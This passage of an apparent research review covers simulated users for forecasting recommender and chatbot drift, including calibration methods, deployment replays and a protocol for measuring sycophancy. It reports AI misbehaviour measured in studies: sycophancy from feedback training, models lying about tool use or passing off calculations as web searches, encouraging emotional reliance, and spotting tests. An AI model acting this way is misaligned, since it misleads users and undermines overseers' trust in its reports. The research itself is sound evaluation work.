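*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) tested the fear that narrow recommendations of political videos change what people believe. Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the simulation of 100 users, were co-authors. The team built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and more than 130,000 recommendations, they altered the recommendations so that some people got a balanced choice of videos and others a politically slanted one. Even strong slants had only limited effects on people's policy views.

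### Forecasts beside findings

The retail experiment compared recommendations with no recommendations, while the Spotify experiment compared personal recommendations with lists of popular podcasts. This difference could explain why their results about variety across people seem to contradict each other. Chaney's simulation fits both results. Its recommenders made users more alike than random suggestions did, and popularity lists made them the most alike, so replacing popular recommendations with personal ones should make people differ more.

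| Outcome | Simulations | Field experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Variety per person, personal recommendations instead of popular ones | Not compared directly | 11.5% lower on Spotify |
| Variety per person, recommendations instead of none | Higher for people who follow recommendations more, especially on Last.fm | Sometimes higher at the retailer |
| Variety across people, personal recommendations instead of popular ones | Higher among Chaney's 100 users | 6.0% higher on Spotify |
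| Variety across people, recommendations instead of none | Lower among Chaney's users and simulated Amazon customers, little change on Last.fm | Lower at the retailer |
| Growth of the effect with repeated retraining | Large in Chaney's simulation | Not tested |
| Political views | Not simulated | Little change after short exposure |

Simulations with hand-written rules therefore correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the cases where a fair comparison is possible. They did so without realistic simulated users, probably because much of the effect comes from how recommenders work. A system that ranks items by past purchases will favour products that have already sold well, as long as users are somewhat inclined to accept its recommendations. None of the LLM simulations has yet predicted a field result that the simpler rules would have missed.

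That is less encouraging for chatbots. The covariance formula from the second section shows that drift toward flattery depends on which answers people reward, and a rule about position in a list does not describe that.

### What a short experiment can't rule out

The YouTube result doesn't refute the simulations, because the large effect in Chaney's results needed repeated retraining. A brief experiment with a recommender that doesn't learn from its participants is more like the version trained only once, so the simulation would also predict a small effect.

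Slow effects are also hard to detect. Suppose each weekly retraining lowers variety by 0.5%. Variety would be about 1% lower after two weeks, which an experiment could easily miss, but 41% lower after two years. The effect could also fade or reverse. In RecLoop, the overlap between OneRec's toy customers rose from about 0.05 to 0.10 by the fourth cycle, then fell to 0.06 by the fifteenth. A study that ended at the fourth cycle would have missed the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues list short observation periods among the main limits of online experiments.

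Even a long experiment can understate the feedback loop's effect if both groups share a recommender. Suppose personalised lists lead half the users toward the same ten podcasts. A system that learns from everyone's listening will then rank those podcasts higher for the other half as well. Both groups end up listening to a narrower range of podcasts, so the difference between them shows only part of the effect. The experiment would also miss any change in what companies produce. Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Netflix use data on viewers to decide what to make. Those companies won't change their plans because a small test group watched something different.

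To test the long-run forecasts, a company would have to divide its users into separate groups, each with its own recommender. Some recommenders would retrain only on their own group's choices, and the others would never retrain. After a year, the difference between the two kinds of group would show the loop's effects, except those on what gets made. Researchers could run simulated users through the same design and publish their forecasts before the real results came in.

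## Building simulated users that transfer to real ones, and testing them

Researchers can test a simulator by training an assistant with it and asking people whether the assistant has improved. Suh and colleagues did this with several assistants that differed only in the simulator used to train them. People noticed a difference from training with a fine-tuned simulator but not from training with a role-playing one.

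### One assistant, four simulators

Every assistant started as the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and all four simulators were based on a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B. The simplest simulator role-played a user and wrote every user message, including the first. The second started with a real WildChat user's opening message and role-played the rest. The third did the same, but with a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing. The fourth also started with real openings, but it had been fine-tuned on real users' messages.

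For the test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing over at least five turns. In each turn they saw answers from two assistants side by side, picked one and continued from it.

| Assistants compared | How often people chose the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
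| Fine-tuned simulator vs role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" here means not trained on simulated conversations. Of the role-playing simulators, people tested only the simplest. It lacked both real opening messages and fine-tuning, so their choices don't show which of the two mattered.

WildBench, an automatic test, helps to separate them. It has 1,024 tasks from real users, and language models grade the answers. The assistants trained with the four simulators beat the untrained one 55.4%, 59.9%, 61.3% and 68.4% of the time, in the order described above. Of the 13-point difference between the simplest simulator and the fine-tuned one, about a third therefore comes from real openings and about two-thirds from fine-tuning. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no clear difference in maths or coding. Advice about a quarrel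 is probably more like the first group, since it has no single correct answer.

Larger role-playing simulators barely helped. Assistants trained with newer 14- and 32-billion-parameter models playing the user beat the untrained assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time. The assistant trained with the original role-playing simulator with varied manners did so 61.3% of the time. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Nearly all of that gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, so three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

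### Testing with a different simulator

Developers usually test an assistant with the same simulator that trained it. Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with the other simulators, including a second fine-tuned one trained on newer conversations. Language models assigned the scores below, which run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
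|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator, but the one trained on role-play falls about ten points behind when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. The usual test would have missed this weakness.

The test with the fine-tuned simulator still overestimated the benefit of training on role-play. The assistant trained that way scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. The simulated and human tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The grading may explain more, because the language models that scored the simulated test had also supplied the reward during training.

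Because those graders supplied the reward, the study tests the simulated users' messages but not their ratings. It also measures what people preferred during a writing task, not whether the assistant harmed them, so a more flattering assistant might have won these comparisons too. To test a forecast of drift, researchers could repeat the experiment with the simulated users' own ratings as the reward.

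### A role-playing simulator that did help

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, then tested it with 201 real people. Participants wrote documents with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

Suh and colleagues adapted their simulator's prompt from this study, so its wording can't explain the difference, but the reward may. To score an answer, Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns and judged the conversation that followed, partly by comparing the finished work with a reference, such as a published article. A clarifying question therefore earned credit if it led to a better document. Asking useful questions may help real people even if the assistant was trained with unrealistically polite simulated users. But the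 two studies also used different assistants and simulators, and neither isolates the cause.

One participant complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Writers who want a good document may dislike the agreement that people in a quarrel enjoy, so a simulator that works for one task should be tested again before being used for the other.

### Staying in the user's role

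*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained UserLM, the fine-tuned simulator mentioned earlier, on 343,951 WildChat conversations. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant.

Two tests measured whether simulators stay in the user's role. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM. In the other, the assistant says it can't help and suggests a different subject. GPT-4o went along with the suggestion 29% of the time, compared with 5% for UserLM. An assistant trained on feedback from such compliant users could steer them toward whatever earns a good rating more easily than it could steer real users. Neither test has human figures for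 comparison, so UserLM could be too stubborn.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and coding tasks. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't test real users on these tasks. UserLM mentioned less of the necessary information and often added demands, such as a ban on certain Python functions, which could make a task harder without making the user more lifelike.

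Fine-tuned simulators helped in Suh's study, yet UserLM scored low on the User-Sim Index, whose customer-service tasks come with long instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle on those tasks too, since it learned from open-ended chats and short summaries of what users wanted. The two tests also measure different things, and a simulator can get average politeness or message length wrong but still expose an assistant to enough realistic confusion and variety to improve it. Neither result settles which simulator to use for studying drift, because neither shows that a fine-tuned simulator rates answers as people do.

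### When simulators agree with one another

If training an assistant for every candidate simulator is too expensive, a researcher might run several simulators and trust the results they agree on. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this idea with survey answers. Six language models played people from 12 countries and answered 60 questions that real people there had answered. An estimate counted as wrong if it was more than 10 percentage points off.

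Disagreement between the models helped identify wrong estimates, especially of differences between countries. The models disagreed more on a wrong estimate of a difference than on a right one 87% of the time. For estimates of the share of people in one country who chose an answer, they disagreed more on the wrong one 71% of the time.

Agreement was much less reassuring. Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons with the most disagreement, as if sending them to human researchers. About half of the rest had no clear verdict. Of those that did, 54.8% were still wrong, down from 63.7%.

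About 58% of the variance in the six models' errors was common to all of them. Roughly two-thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so it canceled out when Zerhoudi compared countries. The rest, about a fifth of the total error variance, remained in the comparisons but didn't make the models disagree, because they all shared it.

Human data can reduce errors that don't show up as disagreement between models. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The typical error in those five fell from 19.4 points to 12.9, while the models disagreed with each other exactly as much as before.

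These percentages come from survey answers, so they don't apply to chatbot ratings, but the same problem occurs there. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol both objected more when an assistant endorsed a mistake than when it corrected one, whereas real users objected more to corrections. A researcher who compared only those two simulators would have seen them agree on the wrong direction of drift.

### Correcting a simulated estimate with a human sample

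The second section described how Persson and colleagues calibrate simulated responses with human data. To write the method as a formula, let x be what is known about a person, s the response of their simulated copy, and μ(x, s) the average response of real people with that x and s. The estimated effect of a new version is then

average of μ(x, s) under the new version − average of μ(x, s) under the old version

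The method depends on *surrogacy*, meaning that once x and s are known, knowing which version a person saw doesn't help predict their response. It also depends on *comparability*, meaning that μ holds for the simulated population too.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more often people approve of an answer that validates them in a quarrel than of a frank one. In earlier human data, people approved of 60% of the answers their simulated copies approved of and 40% of the answers their copies disapproved of. In the new simulation, 80% of copies approve of the validating answer, so the calibrated estimate of real approval is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The researcher then shows each answer to 1,000 new people.

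| | Approve of validating answer | Approve of frank answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated copies | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Calibrated estimate | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| New human sample | 62% | 48% | 14 points |

Calibration overcorrected the exaggeration, leaving the gap 8 points too small. Surrogacy failed because the validating answer pleased people in a way that their copies' ratings didn't capture. The researcher can correct the calibrated estimates by adding each answer's average error in the new sample, which is +6 points for the validating answer and −2 for the frank one.

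These differences change the forecast of drift. With β at 5 and validation starting at 10%, the formula from the second section predicts that validation will reach 33% after one round if we use the raw gap, 13% if we use the calibrated gap and 18% if we use the corrected gap.

Nearly all the precision in this example comes from the human sample. If simulated and real responses have a correlation of ρ, even a very large simulation can replace at most a fraction ρ² of the people needed for a given precision. The correlation here is about 0.2, the same as for the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested, so the simulation could replace at most about 4% of the participants. At a correlation of 0.8, it could replace up to 64%.

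Randomness in the language model's answers also shrinks calibrated effects. In a simple linear case, the share of the true effect that survives is V / (V + n/K), where V is the variance of the model's typical responses, n is the variance of its random noise and K is the number of responses averaged for each person. If n is four times V, using one response per person recovers 20% of the effect, and averaging ten recovers 71%.

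On the Upworthy headlines, the best two calibration methods recovered 62% and 68% of the human effect, up from 39%. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

A company can look for failures of surrogacy by checking whether the calibrated average matches the human average for each version in its past experiments. This requires a record like the 40 A/B tests that Łajewska used to evaluate personas built from months of real behaviour. A calibration that passes can still fail on a new version. In a made-up example from Persson and colleagues, a calibration that had worked on two earlier versions was off by 0.14 when estimating a new version's effect, which was 0.72.

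### Replaying real conversations

Some tests avoid simulated users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. A language model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. After the new model was released, the OpenAI team counted the same behaviours in live conversations and compared the two sets of counts.

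When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But with GPT-5.4, their predictions of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
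| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second and third rows are closest to the harms researchers fear from training on user feedback, and in both the real rate rose well above the forecast. Each replay covers only one answer, so it could miss reliance that builds up over a conversation, but early trials with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The team did not track sycophancy as a category, though anyone repeating the method could add it.

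The team also measured how much of the error came from replaying conversations that users had held with the previous model. Technical differences between the replays and the live product contributed more to most of the largest errors than the use of old conversations did. Without those technical differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that users' messages did not change drastically between these two models, although they might change more with a model that differed greatly from the previous one.

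Another advantage of replays over invented conversations is that models are less likely to recognise replays as tests. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was close to the rate for real conversations.

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat instead. Its older conversations correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more often. In either case, a replay can show that a retrained model has drifted but can't show how users will rate it next.

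### Asking every version the same questions

*SycoDrift*, a set of 3,298 test messages, makes versions of a model easier to compare because every version gets the same ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote each message to tempt a chatbot into agreeing with a particular invented person, and labelled whether the person's claim was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The labels matter because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Their automatic grader matched the majority of human readers on 92% of 299 examples.

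Despite its name, *SycoDrift* doesn't follow a model through rounds of training on user feedback, though a researcher could use it that way by running the same messages after each round. No simulated user reacts to the answers, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the persona. But the test also can't detect a model that misbehaves only after several turns, or only with people unlike those in the set.

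Two results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues show what such a study must hold constant. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any training. A company that improved its chatbot's memory between rounds could mistake that effect for drift. A separate experiment trained a small model on scores from other language models. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher when the scoring models were instructed to value qualities such as supportiveness than when they were instructed to play those qualities down. A reward from language models can therefore push a chatbot toward sycophancy without any users.

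They also examined which answers people prefer in three public datasets. When someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings from people unlike a product's users could therefore appear to confirm a forecast that points in the wrong direction, so the human data should come from people who resemble those users.

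### A protocol for one forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to predict how often a chatbot, after three rounds of training on users' ratings, will tell people who describe a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. This behaviour is common enough to measure and much less dangerous to study than drug advice.

Before training starts, the researcher measures the human feedback gap and calibrates the simulated users. Suppose the gap is 14 points, as in the example above. With β at 5 and a starting rate of 10%, the formula predicts rates of 18%, 31% and 48% after the first, second and third rounds if the gap stays the same. This forecast doesn't require simulated users, so it is the baseline, and forecasts made with them need to be more accurate.

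Simulated users can help by predicting how the gap will change as the chatbot changes. Suppose they respond less favorably to validation as they see more of it, and their calibrated gap falls to 8 points in the second round and 2 in the third. The forecast for the three rounds then becomes 18%, 25% and 27%. A sample of 1,000 people per answer leaves each gap uncertain by about 4 points. If all the errors are in the same direction, the third-round forecast ranges from 17% to 40% with simulated users and from 33% to 62% without them.

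The researcher publishes both forecasts, the predicted gaps, the training settings and the test questions before collecting more human data. The forecast should come from at least two simulators built on different models, with the main one named in advance. The researcher also asks the simulated users about traits that no chatbot could change, to check that each user stays the same person from round to round. Williams and colleagues registered their replay forecasts this way, and later found a copying error that had favoured their method. A public record makes such corrections easier to check.

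The human loop then works as follows:

1. In each round, 2,000 people describe a quarrel of their own. Half receive a validating answer from the current chatbot and half a frank one, and each person gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. A reward model learns from the ratings, and the researcher retrains the chatbot on its predictions.
3. The researcher trains a control chatbot in the same way, but with the ratings shuffled at random among the answers. Any change in the control comes from the training procedure and not from what people liked.
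4. Both chatbots answer the same fixed messages and the same replayed openings from real conversations about quarrels. People check a sample of the automatic grades after every round, in case the grader copes badly with new phrasing.

Half the participants should return from the previous round, because people's tastes may fade with use. Three sessions may be too few to show this, so a longer study would test that part of the forecast more fairly. Everyone should read a balanced answer before leaving, since even one sycophantic conversation can make people less willing to repair a relationship. At ten minutes per session and the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid, the three rounds would cost about £12,000. The researcher should run the whole loop at least twice, because a single loop could drift unusually far by chance.

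The published plan should include a table like this one, so that nobody can reinterpret the result afterwards.

| Validation after three rounds | Verdict on the simulated users |
|---|---|
| No higher than in the control | Failed: wrong about the direction |
| Higher than in the control, but below 17% | Failed: predicted too much drift |
| 17–33% | Passed, and did better than the formula alone |
| 33–40% | Undecided: both forecasts fit |
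| Above 40% | Failed: predicted too little drift |

The simulated users should also fail the test if the gap measured with real users in any round differs from the predicted gap by more than 6 points, which is more than sampling error would usually explain. Without this rule, two opposite errors could cancel and produce the right final figure. If the gaps match in the first round but not in the third, the simulated users copied people's initial tastes but not how those tastes changed.

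This design can't test whether the chatbot singles out rare users. The researcher would need about 400 members of a group that makes up 2% of users to measure its feedback gap to within 10 points, and would have to screen around 20,000 people to find them.
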